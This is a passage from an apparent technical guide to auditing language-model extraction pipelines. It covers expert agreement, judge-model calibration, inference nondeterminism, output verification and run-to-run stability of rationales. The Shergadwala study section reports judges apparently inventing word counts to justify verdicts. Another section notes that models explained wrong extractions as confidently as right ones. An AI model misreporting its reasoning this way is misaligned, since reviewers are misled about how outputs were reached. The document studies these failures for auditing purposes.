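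Disagreement between the experts can't explain the model's errors on citations, because the experts agreed almost perfectly there. About 28% of the model's citations were irrelevant to the issue. Most of these did appear in the judgment, so the filter can't remove them, as it tests only whether a citation is present. The experts may have agreed partly because both listed citations for the model's wording of the issue rather than their own. The sample is also small, and the 95% interval for the model's precision runs from 54% to 90%. Piccioli and colleagues rightly calculated this interval by resampling whole judgments, since citations from one judgment tend to be right or wrong together.

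On 31 judgments, the parser alone, applied to the reasoning section, found 96% of the citations that Expert A considered relevant and 88% of those that Expert B did. The model found 77% and 78%. The model's list contained fewer irrelevant citations, and only the model could link each citation to an issue, but a developer who needs just a list of citations for each judgment might reasonably choose the parser.

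The experts accepted 81% of the model's reasons for citing a source, and their average ratings for the free-text fields were all above 4.6 out of 5. As in the invented example, kappa was low despite high agreement. On the form of the summaries, the experts gave identical scores for 79% of the issues and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered scales that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.98. Piccioli and colleagues consider AC2 the more accurate measure here. The experts agreed that these summaries were good, but they saw hardly any bad ones, so the ratings don't show whether they would have agreed about those.

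### Passages that a lawyer could not use

Namazov and colleagues got much worse assessments from their expert. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a small classifier, to read the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and predict whether the court had found a violation. The classifier doesn't write text, so they used two algorithms, MaRC and ISR, to pick out the passages that seemed to matter most to its prediction. MaRC learns which words it can blank out without changing the prediction. ISR tries several ways of scoring words and chooses between them for each case.

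For ten cases, one expert marked the passages that supported a violation. A second expert then read only the passages chosen by the first expert and by each algorithm, and judged whether each set of passages supported a violation and whether it was sufficient to conclude that one had occurred. ISR's passages met neither criterion in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's met neither in seven. Many were fragments, such as "stated that, based" or a date with the event cut off.

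The algorithms' passages were in lower case with broken punctuation, so the expert could easily have told them from a colleague's. Only one expert judged the passages. Even so, another lawyer would be very unlikely to accept these fragments. A generative model that quotes whole sentences would not produce such fragments, so the failure rates don't apply to the pipelines described earlier.

The researchers also had to change what the experts judged. They had planned to collect a separate verdict on each passage, but single passages conveyed too little. On five earlier cases, the experts had found only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supportive. A registry could face the same problem with values that depend on several findings, and it should decide during the pilot whether to collect verdicts on single passages.

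MaRC did best on Namazov and colleagues' main tests of whether passages influenced the classifier, although the expert rejected most of the passages it selected. If those tests are right, MaRC shows fairly faithfully that the classifier relies on text a lawyer would not rely on. The expert's rejection would then be a reason to distrust the classifier, and replacing MaRC's fragments with more plausible passages would hide the problem.

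### Calibrating a judge model against experts

Experts can't read every rationale, so anyone using a judge model as a routine check in a pipeline needs to know how closely its verdicts match the experts'. Raw agreement is a poor guide. In the example with 100 rationales, a judge that accepted everything would agree with each expert 91 times, more often than the experts agree with each other. Its AC1 would be 0.90, but its kappa would be zero.

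Namazov and colleagues gave three open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 the same task as the expert, on the same 30 sets of passages. Llama 3.1 did best, with a kappa of 0.40 on sufficiency and 0.29 on support. Mixtral reached 0.22 and 0.03, and Gemma 2 got −0.03 and −0.23, which is no better than guessing. Adding four of the expert's verdicts on similar cases to the prompt improved Gemma's scores but lowered Llama's. All these results are very uncertain because there were so few documents, and the interval for Llama's 0.40 runs from 0.05 to 0.71. Current models may well do better, but a registry would have to test them.

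Agreement between judges is no substitute for checking them against an expert. When the prompt included a polished version of the expert's explanations, Mixtral and Gemma agreed with each other on sufficiency with a kappa of 0.87, but their kappas with the expert were only about 0.2. A majority vote between such judges would mostly repeat their shared mistakes.

The check on REACT's judge is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to decide whether a model's findings and reasons matched the experts', then compared its decisions with those of three physicians on 100 cases. They report an average consistency of 0.89 for findings and 0.84 for reasons, and conclude that the judge is good enough. But both averages lie outside their own 95% confidence intervals, as do both averages for GPT-4 Turbo, so the calculation probably contains an error. The task was also easier than judging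 support, because the judge was given the experts' answers.

Two rates are more informative than a single agreement figure: the share of supported rationales that the judge accepts, a, and the share of unsupported ones that it wrongly accepts, b. With these, the registry can also correct the judge's results for the whole database. If the judge accepts a share q of all rationales, and s is the share that experts would consider supported, then:

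q = a × s + b × (1 − s), so s = (q − b) / (a − b)

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of the supported rationales in the expert sample and 40% of the unsupported ones. If it accepts 84% of the whole database, the corrected estimate of the share that is supported is (0.84 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.80. This assumes the judge errs at the same rates across the database as in the sample, which may not hold for a new hospital or a new field. The correction also becomes unstable when the two acceptance rates are close together. If the experts reject only nine rationales in a random sample, the estimate of the judge's acceptance rate for unsupported rationales will be very rough, which is another reason to show the experts extra cases that are likely to be bad.

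### What the experts can't see

Experts may approve a model's explanations even when its extractions are poor. Li and Zhu tested gpt-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, on six medical extraction datasets and had domain experts review 200 samples for each task. The experts judged the explanations true to the input text in 91% to 96% of samples. The extractions reached F1 scores of only 10 to 40 when every part of an entry had to be correct. On the hardest task, finding pairs of medical terms and the relation between them, F1 was 9.9, but the experts approved 91% of the explanations.

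The experts needed only the text, the extracted entries and the explanation to give this score, which Li and Zhu call "faithful_reasoning". If a second model had written the same explanations afterwards, without any knowledge of the first model's computation, the experts would have given the same ratings. The ratings therefore can't be evidence about how gpt-3.5-turbo arrived at its entries. The same limitation applies to the tax experts' acceptance of 81% of the citation reasons, which Piccioli and colleagues also describe as faithful.

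Expert approval is still useful evidence that a rationale is supported and plausible. Experts should rate support and plausibility separately on the annotation form, because a rationale can sound right to an oncologist but break a registry's coding rule.

Li and Zhu also had the experts judge the explanation for each extracted entry. The experts found 88% to 95% of the explanations reasonable, but this figure covers only entries that the model got right. They noticed that the model explained its wrong entries just as confidently, and its stated confidence was about 80% whether the entry was right or wrong. An audit should include the wrong entries and record how often experts find their explanations convincing, because a reviewer who reads only the rationale is most likely to miss errors with convincing explanations.

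## Making a run repeatable

Experts can only judge the rationale that the pipeline stored. If the registry processes the same note again the next day, it may get a different rationale, and sometimes a different value, although nobody has touched the note or the prompt. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DETENT*, treat a model's output as a function of everything that can affect it. Slightly simplified:

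y = F(x, s, B, D, M)

The output y depends on five variables. The prompt, including the note, is x, and s is the seed for random sampling. B is the batch, which consists of the other requests the server is processing at the same time. D is the deployment, which covers hardware and software, and M is the model's weights, which a provider can update or retire. Bitwise reproducibility means that the same x yields exactly the same y on every run. To achieve it, an operator has to fix s, B, D and M or make sure they have no effect.

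### Random sampling

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. At temperature 0, the server picks the token with the highest logit. At higher temperatures it adds some randomness. Most current serving software, according to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, picks the token i with the highest value of

ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the logit, T the temperature and gᵢ random noise computed from the seed. The same seed always gives the same noise, so if the logits are identical, the choice is too. SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running models, accepts a separate seed with each request, as described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*.

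On paper, then, temperature 0 or a fixed seed should be enough. In practice the logits themselves change from run to run.

### How other people's requests change an answer

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, has this example, in which 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

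```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20  =  0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)  =  0.1
```

In the first line, rounding wipes out the 0.1 as soon as it meets the huge number. In the second, the huge numbers cancel first and the 0.1 survives. Rounding errors inside a language model are far smaller, but they can still change its output:

1. The server collects requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them as one batch, because this uses the GPU much more efficiently.
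2. Each operation runs in a kernel, a small GPU program, which adds up long lists of numbers for every request.
3. In a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can do whole sums on its own. In a small batch some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores and combines the partial results at the end.
4. The numbers for one patient's note are therefore added in an order that depends on how busy the server is, and the logits come out slightly different.
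5. If two tokens have almost equal logits, the difference can change which one is on top.
6. The model continues from the token it has just written, so all the later text can change as well.

The kernels that a language model normally uses don't depend on which core finishes first, so Thinking Machines Lab disputes the common explanation that runs differ because parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results. The server would also give identical results if it received exactly the same set of requests, but customers can't control what others send.

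Batching may not be the only cause of variation on a given machine. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found in *BlockLock* that the default attention software on an H100 GPU gave varying results even when it processed one request at a time. In one run, a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th token, so a different token ranked first and the rest of the text diverged. The variation stopped when they switched to other attention software. An operator should therefore test single requests before attributing variation to batching.

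In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a busy server. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and hardly any tokens matched after it.

Thinking Machines Lab also tested a whole model, sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different responses of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in every response. Then 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, and an auditor comparing the texts by eye might dismiss the difference, but it changed what the model wrote next in those eight responses.

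Long rationales should vary more between runs than short values. Xin and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 school maths problems at temperature 0 under three levels of server load. The load changed the text of 790 responses but the final answer in only 33. This suggests that when a registry repeats an extraction, the reasoning trace will often differ from the stored one even when the value doesn't. A one-line quotation has fewer tokens and so fewer chances to diverge.

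### Making the batch irrelevant

Thinking Machines Lab solved this by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman responses were identical, but generation took longer. On a smaller model, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with the standard settings, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds after some improvement. SGLang built a deterministic mode on the same kernels, and LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34%. vLLM, another widely used serving program, now also has a batch-invariant mode.

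These modes cover less than their names suggest. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines determinism for the whole system, requiring that, for a fixed model and deployment, two requests with the same prompt and initial sampling state produce identical logits and tokens at every position both runs reach. The definition doesn't mention batches, so it must also hold when the server reads a long prompt in chunks or reuses results cached for an earlier request. An extraction pipeline may reuse cached results constantly, since all its prompts for a field can begin with the same coding rules.

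Qin and colleagues tested two configurations each of vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes by comparing complete sets of logits. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations passed every test. With Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some comparisons in every category. One vLLM configuration matched on 193 of 296 pairs when the batch changed and on none of 90 when the chunk size changed. Different logits often still lead to the same token, so these figures don't measure how often the text would have changed. Because results varied by model and configuration, an operator should test the exact model and settings in use before promising that a run is repeatable.

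The Vosti system chooses its kernels at the start and never switches. It reuses cached results only after checking that the earlier text was exactly the same. It passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. A machine-checked proof covers its scheduling and caching, and separate automated checks cover the kernels. The proof relies on assumptions about how the compiler and the GPU behave.

Three other systems published in 2026 try to keep the fast standard kernels as far as possible.

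LLM-42 lets the server generate text at full speed, then checks it. The same model reprocesses every few dozen tokens in a pass of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order. If the pass gives a different token, the server discards everything from that point, takes the token from the checking pass and continues. It also replaces the cached intermediate results with those from the checking pass, because small differences there could affect later tokens. The user receives only checked text. A customer can choose this for individual requests, which suits a hospital that needs repeatable extractions from a server that also drafts letters.

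BlockLock keeps the shape of the batch constant. The server always processes the same number of requests together and pads each prompt to a fixed width for its length class, so changes in shape no longer alter how the kernels split the sums. In Qi and colleagues' tests, which changed only the other requests in the batch, 52.59% of paired runs produced the same full text with ordinary padding, and all did with BlockLock. They did not test random sampling or mixture-of-experts models, a common design in which each token uses only part of the network.

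According to DETENT, many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and results vary because the server switches between kernels as the batch changes. DETENT analyses the code that chooses the kernel, finds the few values through which the batch can affect that choice, and holds them constant. A tuning step picks the fastest settings for the expected traffic.

| System | What the guarantee covers | Reported cost |
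|---|---|---|
| LLM-42 | Requests that ask for it | 911 tokens per second instead of 931 when one request in 11 asks for it; SGLang's deterministic mode managed 415 |
| Vosti | All requests, on one model and deployment | Slower than the standard modes and SGLang's deterministic mode; faster at generating text than vLLM's batch-invariant mode |
| BlockLock | Protected requests, at one batch size on one deployment | 5.4% to 6.9% more latency than standard vLLM |
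| DETENT | All requests, while the tuned settings stay the same | 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard latency per token; 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes |

The overheads come from different models and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Xin and colleagues did compare DETENT with their own adaptation of LLM-42. When every request had to be repeatable, the adaptation's median latency was about four to five times DETENT's.

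Because of DETENT's condition, the audit record has to include the server's tuned settings, and an auditor has to restore them before rerunning an old case. If an operator retunes the server for new traffic, the same prompt can produce different text, because the new settings may add the numbers in a different order. Without retuning, though, a change in traffic can slow the server, by a factor of about four in one test.

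### Hardware and software versions

None of these systems is guaranteed to produce the same bits on another type of GPU. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's service built around repeatable runs. All 10,000 runs matched exactly on two machines with the same type of GPU, but none matched between an A100 and an H100, successive generations from the same manufacturer. The comparison included the logits, which differed by only about one part in ten million, so much of the text may still have been the same.

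Software can't remove this difference on the GPU itself. Graziani, in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026), reports that the matrix units in recent GPUs depart from the usual rounding standard in undocumented ways, and that no software setting makes them agree across devices. An ordinary processor can imitate them, however, and *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduced 100,000 small GPU matrix multiplications bit for bit this way. This is slow, but an auditor may only need to repeat one case. Nobody has yet built the method into a complete model, so an institution that wants to repeat its runs in ten years should plan to keep a working machine of the same type.

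Alves and colleagues also fix the driver and library versions, and they identify the software package by its hash instead of a version label. They turn off features that choose kernels automatically. During testing, they traced some variation to faulty memory chips and fixed it by turning on the hardware's error correction.

### Silent updates and retirement

Requesting a dated snapshot instead of an alias is supposed to keep the model the same, but the provider can still change how it is served. Serving mistakes can affect the output more than rounding does. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's serving software that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, and some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. A registry that used the model to fill fields during those weeks would have recorded the correct model name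 even for any fields the bug corrupted.

Open-weight models hosted by companies can also differ from the published versions. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that were statistically incompatible with those of the original models. Some providers may have reduced the numerical precision to save money, but a configuration mistake could have the same effect.

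Once a model is retired, customers can no longer run it at all. A customer who knows the retirement date should run the old and new models on the same set of expert-labelled notes while both are available, and keep all the outputs. Any audit test that needs new output from the old model, such as a test on an altered note, also has to happen before that date.

### What customers and operators can control

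| Source of variation | Customer of a closed service | Operator of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Set temperature 0 or a seed, if the service accepts them | Use seeded sampling |
| Batching | No control | Use a tested deterministic mode |
| Hardware and software | Store any fingerprint the provider returns | Fix the GPU type, drivers and software package |
| Model updates | Request a dated snapshot and watch for drift | Store the weights and their hash |
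| Retirement | Keep raw outputs and compare models in advance | Keep the weights and a suitable machine |

A customer can watch for drift by sending the same small set of prompts every week and comparing the distribution of answers. A single changed answer means little, because batching alone can cause it. *From Models to Services* (2026) identifies a statistical test of this kind as the only check in its survey that a customer can run without the provider's help. A customer who has the published weights can use the test to compare the service with the real model. In one evaluation, the test used about ten samples per prompt and detected a range of changes with a median power of 77.4%, so it often missed them. For a closed model, the customer can only compare the service with its own past outputs, which can reveal a change but can't show that the service was running the named model to begin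 with.

### Checking that the named model produced a stored output

If an operator has fixed everything that affects the output, an auditor only has to rerun the prompt and compare the new text with the stored one byte for byte. Alves and colleagues build their service on this check. For each request, the company running the model signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the output, and anyone who doubts the result can ask independent machines to repeat the run. If the outputs don't match, the company loses money it deposited in advance.

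A validator can check part of an output without regenerating the rest, because a repeatable model given the prompt and the first half of its own answer will generate the same second half. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) uses this property to have validators rerun only randomly chosen segments.

Most stored outputs come from servers that were not bitwise reproducible, so an honest rerun may differ. Karvonen and colleagues' method, DiFR, allows for this. The verifier gives a trusted copy of the model the prompt and the complete stored output in one pass. This is faster than generating the text again, and one odd token can't derail everything after it. For each position, the verifier works out which token it would have chosen with the same seed, then calculates how far the stored token fell short:

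gap = (ℓᵥ + T × gᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + T × g꜀)

Here v is the verifier's choice and c is the token in the record. The gap is zero when they match, which happened for over 98% of tokens from correctly configured servers. Rounding produces small gaps at near ties, whereas a different model or setting produces more and larger gaps. The average gap over 300 tokens was enough to detect almost perfectly that a server had cut the precision of the weights to four bits. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

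The output for the three-line note has only about twenty tokens, so an auditor would have to pool many records. Auditing extraction may take more tokens than these figures suggest, because a cheaper model would often produce the same brackets, field names and copied text. The method is therefore better for detecting a server that was misconfigured for a month than for checking one suspicious record.

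Repeating a run also requires the weights, the full prompt and the seed (no seed is needed at temperature 0). Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of closed services have neither the weights nor the seed, and that the provider may add hidden instructions to the prompt. A receipt signed by the provider doesn't help much, because it is only a claim by the party under suspicion.

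Cryptographic proofs could eventually fill this gap. The provider publishes a commitment, a kind of hash that fixes the model without revealing it, and attaches to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it. Song's system checks randomly chosen parts of the computation. By default, it tolerates a provider that replaces just under half of the tokens, and stricter settings require more computation. The tests covered complete models with at most a few billion parameters.

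Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proves every step for models of about 32 billion parameters. This takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, which seems affordable for a disputed case. But the proof covers a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and that version's preferred token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. A registry would therefore have to use the whole-number version for its extractions from the start. The proofs also leak some information about the weights, so Solberg recommends them for open models.

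Rerunning a case shows that the named model gives this output for this prompt, but not that the original run took place, and better engineering won't change that. Someone could have produced the output last week and backdated it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) makes the same point about cryptographic proofs of a replay. For evidence of the original run, the auditor still depends on the timestamps and the hashes deposited with a third party.

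### Outputs that nobody can regenerate

A stored reasoning trace remains evidence of what the model output on that day, even if the provider has since retired the model. How good the evidence is depends on how well the log was protected. An auditor can still search the source note for the quotation and ask an expert whether it supports the extracted value, since neither task needs the model.

A rerun that produces different text doesn't show that the record is wrong either. If someone had stored one of the eight "New York City" responses, a second run would almost certainly have produced something else, but the record would still have been accurate. Replacing the stored trace with the new one would be a mistake, because the value in the registry came from the first run.

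Exact repetition does not show that an output is good. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of a server that outputs the same meaningless token for every prompt, which fully meets their definition of determinism. On a deterministic server, a pipeline that quotes the father's cancer as evidence for the patient's metastases will make the same mistake on every run. Repetition also does not make a rationale more faithful, because the server repeats any hidden shortcut along with the quotation.

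Determinism can hide how easily a model could have returned a different quotation. On an ordinary server, two almost equally likely quotations will both turn up if the registry runs the note often enough. A deterministic server at temperature 0 always returns the same one, so 1,000 identical runs contain no more information than the first. To find out how easily the quotation would change, the registry has to vary something, such as the seed (at a temperature above 0) or the wording of the prompt.

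## Measuring how values and rationales vary between runs

A registry that measures stability between runs should score values and rationales separately, because a pipeline can return "yes" on every run but quote a different line each time to support it.

### A protocol for repeated runs

The registry should choose the notes by a rule fixed in advance, such as every fortieth note in date order, so that nobody can pick easy cases. The sample has to include notes with no relevant evidence, since the model may answer "no" on one run and "not documented" on the next.

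The repeats should use the production settings, including the prompt, model snapshot, temperature, reasoning setting and provider. Each run should start a new conversation, and the developer should switch off any cache that returns stored answers. The repeats should also cover every stage of the pipeline. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) reports that scores mostly varied little over three runs, but suggests that extracting from each paper and then combining the results in a separate step can add variation.

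Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, applied a protocol like this to records that closely resemble extraction records. The models read public regulatory documents for blood glucose meters and judged whether they met a given requirement. Each output had a label ("Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine"), a reason and verbatim quotations. Suzuki sent 70 prompts to 14 commercial deployments (each a single model accessed through a single provider) five times a day on two consecutive days. An output that a program couldn't parse counted as different in every field.

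The table shows how many of the 70 prompts gave differing results within the first day, for six of the deployments:

| Deployment | Label differed | Cited passages differed | Any text differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
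| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 | 70 |

In 12 of the 14 deployments, the cited passages changed on more prompts than the label did. One requirement was that a study include at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" and quoted a study of ten meters. In another run the same day, it answered "Not satisfied" and quoted a different study in the same document, which had tested five meters twice each. The other three runs gave "Cannot determine". A registry that stored only one of these outputs would have no sign of the other two answers.

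Testing on a single day can miss changes. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs on each day, but its label for one or two prompts changed from one day to the next. The two Claude Haiku 4.5 rows show that stability depends on the service as well as the model. When Suzuki set reasoning to the lowest level in the eight deployments that allowed it, label changes became more common in seven of them, so a developer who changes that setting has to measure stability again.

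### Word overlap between quotations

The simplest way to compare two quotations is to count the words they share. Jaccard similarity divides the number of different words that appear in both by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one run on the three-line note quotes "CT shows multiple liver lesions" and another quotes "multiple liver lesions consistent with metastases". Together the quotes cover eight words and share three of them, so J = 3/8 = 0.375. If one run quotes all of line 1 and the other quotes all of line 2, J = 0, although both lines support the value.

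The measure can also rank passages in the wrong order. Line 2 and line 3, the sentence about the father, both contain "cancer", which gives them an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11. That makes line 3 closer to line 2 than the passage about the liver lesions is. Counting shared words also can't capture how much a single word can change the meaning. "No evidence of metastases" and "evidence of metastases" score 0.75, although they mean opposite things.

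Low overlap is therefore a reason to check whether each quotation supports the value given. It is a fault only if a quotation fails that check, as line 3 would.

Suzuki's comparison of passages avoids some of these difficulties by using positions. Two quotations count as the same passage if their positions in the same document overlap. The two fragments of line 1 then count as one passage and line 2 as another, which is probably how a registrar would see them. The audit record already has the character offsets needed for this comparison.

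With more than two runs, the usual score is the average agreement over all pairs of runs. If three of five runs quote line 1 and two quote line 2, four of the ten pairs match and the average is 0.4. The score is this low even if both lines are good evidence.

In the trial-abstract experiment by Windisch and colleagues, the average word overlap between quotations from three runs was about 0.90 for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but 0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash. The judges also found Gemini's quotations inadequate most often.

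Piccioli and colleagues ran their tax-judgment pipeline twice on the same 50 judgments. The two runs agreed less than two experts did, especially on legal citations. On issues, F1 was 78.3 between the runs and 88.1 between the experts; on citations, it was 73.2 and 97.1. For seven of the 63 issues that both runs found, the runs had no citation in common. The gap on citations is partly due to the set-up. They compared the runs before the filter removed invented citations, and each run worded the issues in its own way, whereas both experts worked from the same wording.

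### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) studied the stability of reasons in more depth, using judge models instead of an extraction pipeline. Four models wrote 320 performance reviews and career statements from 80 invented employee profiles. The same four models then judged every text against a list of yes/no questions, such as whether it kept to a word limit or had a constructive tone, and gave a brief justification and an answer for each. Every judge assessed every text 90 times at temperature 0, in groups of 5 to 30 repeats. The models, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, are now old.

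On average, the judges repeated their verdicts more than 99% of the time. Their reasons were much less stable on some questions:

| Question for the judge | Stability of the reasons |
|---|---|
| Does the review have at most 200 words? | 19% |
| Is the career vision action-oriented? | 35% |
| Does the review avoid absolute terms such as "always"? | 47% |
| Is the slogan punchy? | 83% |
| Does the statement contain at least two listed skills? | 92% |
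| Does the review contain at least two of the given project examples? | 96% |

The reasons were most stable when the judges had to check whether specific items were in the text. When many words could serve as evidence, as with "action-oriented", the judges cited "transform" on one run and "lead" on another.

To get these percentages, a program first reduced each justification to its core. For a word limit this was the number, for an exact phrase the text in quotation marks, and for a question of style the sentence without its common words. A small language model then turned each core into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lay close together, and a clustering algorithm grouped the vectors that were nearly identical. The stability score is the size of the largest group as a share of all runs:

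R = 100 × (runs in the largest group) / (all runs)

The result depends heavily on how close two vectors must be to be grouped together. Shergadwala set a strict threshold, a cosine distance of 0.05, because a looser one would have grouped "155" with "156". That makes sense for a word count, where at most one of them is right. But a judge that counts 155 and then 156 scores the same as one that counts 155 and then 300, so the 19% doesn't show how far apart the counts were. For numbers, an auditor should also report the range. On questions of style, the same threshold may separate two sentences that make the same point in different words, so some of the low scores there may reflect only rephrasing.

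The score also depends on the number of runs, so scores based on different numbers of runs can't be compared. For the 200-word limit, the score was 33% with five runs and 19% with all 90. Part of this fall is arithmetic, because with five runs the largest group always contains at least 20% of them. A judge that picked one of ten counts at random would average about 36% over five runs and approach 10% as the number of runs grew. For a few questions, the score rose with more runs, probably because the algorithm merges two groups when enough intermediate wordings link them. The score for whether a text was valid JSON, for example, rose from 69% to 88%.

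A judge's verdict can stay the same while its word counts vary, because a text of about 190 words is within the limit whether the judge counts 185 or 192. The verdict may well be right, but someone who reads only one justification will think the judge counted correctly. Shergadwala argues that the judges made up numbers to justify a verdict they had already reached. The experiment doesn't establish this, and the prompt listed the justification before the answer.

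Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything that a program can check exactly. For a registry, that would include counting the days between two dates or checking whether a tumour is larger than a cut-off. The model would then only have to find the dates or the measurement, which is much closer to the tasks with stable reasons.

### Questions about facts and questions about reasons

Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, found a similar pattern in extraction. They ran one prompt in DeepSeek eight times, each in a new conversation, on one paper about a computer simulation of shop staff. The prompt had 44 questions about how that paper's researchers had used data. For each question, Siebers and Frantz compared all 28 pairs of answers by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two texts have nearly the same content.

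| Type of question | Number of questions | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 1 | 0.921 |
| Descriptive ("what" or "which") | 23 | 0.750 |
| Evaluative (how good the paper's reporting is) | 5 | 0.586 |
| Explanatory ("why") | 13 | 0.551 |

The factual figure is weak evidence because it comes from a single question, which asked for the paper's reference. The difference between descriptive and explanatory questions is better supported, and it was almost as large when Siebers and Frantz compared four models with each other. They suggest that descriptive answers stay close to particular passages, while many different explanations are possible.

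The measure has acknowledged limits. It detects shared topics but not whether an answer is correct, and different wording lowers the score even when the content is the same. One paper and one model are also a small basis for a general rule. Still, a registry should expect the free-text part of a rationale to vary more than the value or the quotation. The two questions with the least stable answers asked for a justification of why something was absent or unused. A registry's reasons for "not documented" could be similarly unstable, because they aren't tied to a specific passage.

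### How many repeats

Two runs over many notes are enough to estimate how often outputs change. The runs have to be compared case by case, because totals can hide most of the changes. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes two identical GPT-5.4 runs that decided which of 1,131 records to keep for a literature review. They kept 493 and 509 records, a difference of 16, but disagreed on 94. Of the 316 records that belonged in the review, 29 were kept by only one run.

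Two runs say much less about any one note. Suppose a note gets its usual value on most runs, and each run has a probability p of giving something else. The chance that n runs all give the usual value is (1 − p)ⁿ. If n runs have all agreed, the largest p that remains plausible at the 95% level is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Identical runs | Chance of a different value that they can't rule out |
|---|---|
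| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Suzuki gives the figure for five runs and concludes that a zero in the results means only that no change appeared. The formula also applies to quotations, so five identical quotations of line 1 are compatible with a pipeline that quotes something else in 40% of runs.

Average scores need fewer repeats than single cases because errors on different cases partly cancel out. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran 10 reasoning strategies and 12 models 30 times each on six tasks, including arithmetic puzzles, programming and question answering. A reasoning strategy is a procedure for using a model, such as having it write out steps or search through several partial solutions. The typical 95% confidence interval for an average score was about five percentage points wide after three runs, two to three after ten, and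 just under two after thirty. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reliably narrow the spread.

A single run can therefore rank two systems in the wrong order. On one question-answering task, the best strategy beat the next best in only 77% of paired runs. These figures are a rough guide for a registry, because none of the benchmark's six tasks is extraction from documents and the benchmark does not compare rationales.

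Support rates also vary between runs. Zhang and colleagues ran their test of clinical quotations three times, and GPT-5.4-mini's quotations fully supported 60.3%, 68.8% and 66.7% of its claims. They also reran the judge each time, which may account for some of the difference. A developer who had changed the prompt between the first two runs could easily have credited the new prompt with the 8.5-point gain.

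For most registries, a sensible plan is to run a few hundred notes twice, then run a smaller random sample ten times or more over several days. It is also worth doing extra runs on the notes whose results changed in the first stage, but the registry should report these separately, since including them with the random sample would make the pipeline look less stable than it is.

### When a vote decides the value

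If a pipeline already runs each note several times, it can store the most common value. When a single run is right 80% of the time, the majority of five independent runs is right 94% of the time. But if a single run is right only 40% of the time and the wrong runs all give the same value, the majority is right 32% of the time. Voting will therefore increase errors in a pipeline that usually misreads notes about relatives.

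Voting also complicates the rationale. Suppose five runs on the three-line note give these results:

| Run | Value | Quotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | line 1 |
| 2 | yes | line 2 |
| 3 | yes | line 3 |
| 4 | not documented | none |
| 5 | not documented | none |

The majority value is "yes", but the three runs that gave it each quoted a different line. A program chose the stored value by counting votes, so no single quotation is the reason for it. If the pipeline stores line 1 because it looks best, the record omits both the vote based on the father's cancer and the two runs that found nothing. A separate vote on the quotation would be worse, because "none" would win with two votes and the record would combine "yes" with no evidence, which no run did.

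The pipeline could discard votes with unsupported quotations before counting. This would remove run 3 and leave a tie for a person to settle. However, the rule favours empty values, because a vote for "not documented" has no quotation and so can't fail the check.

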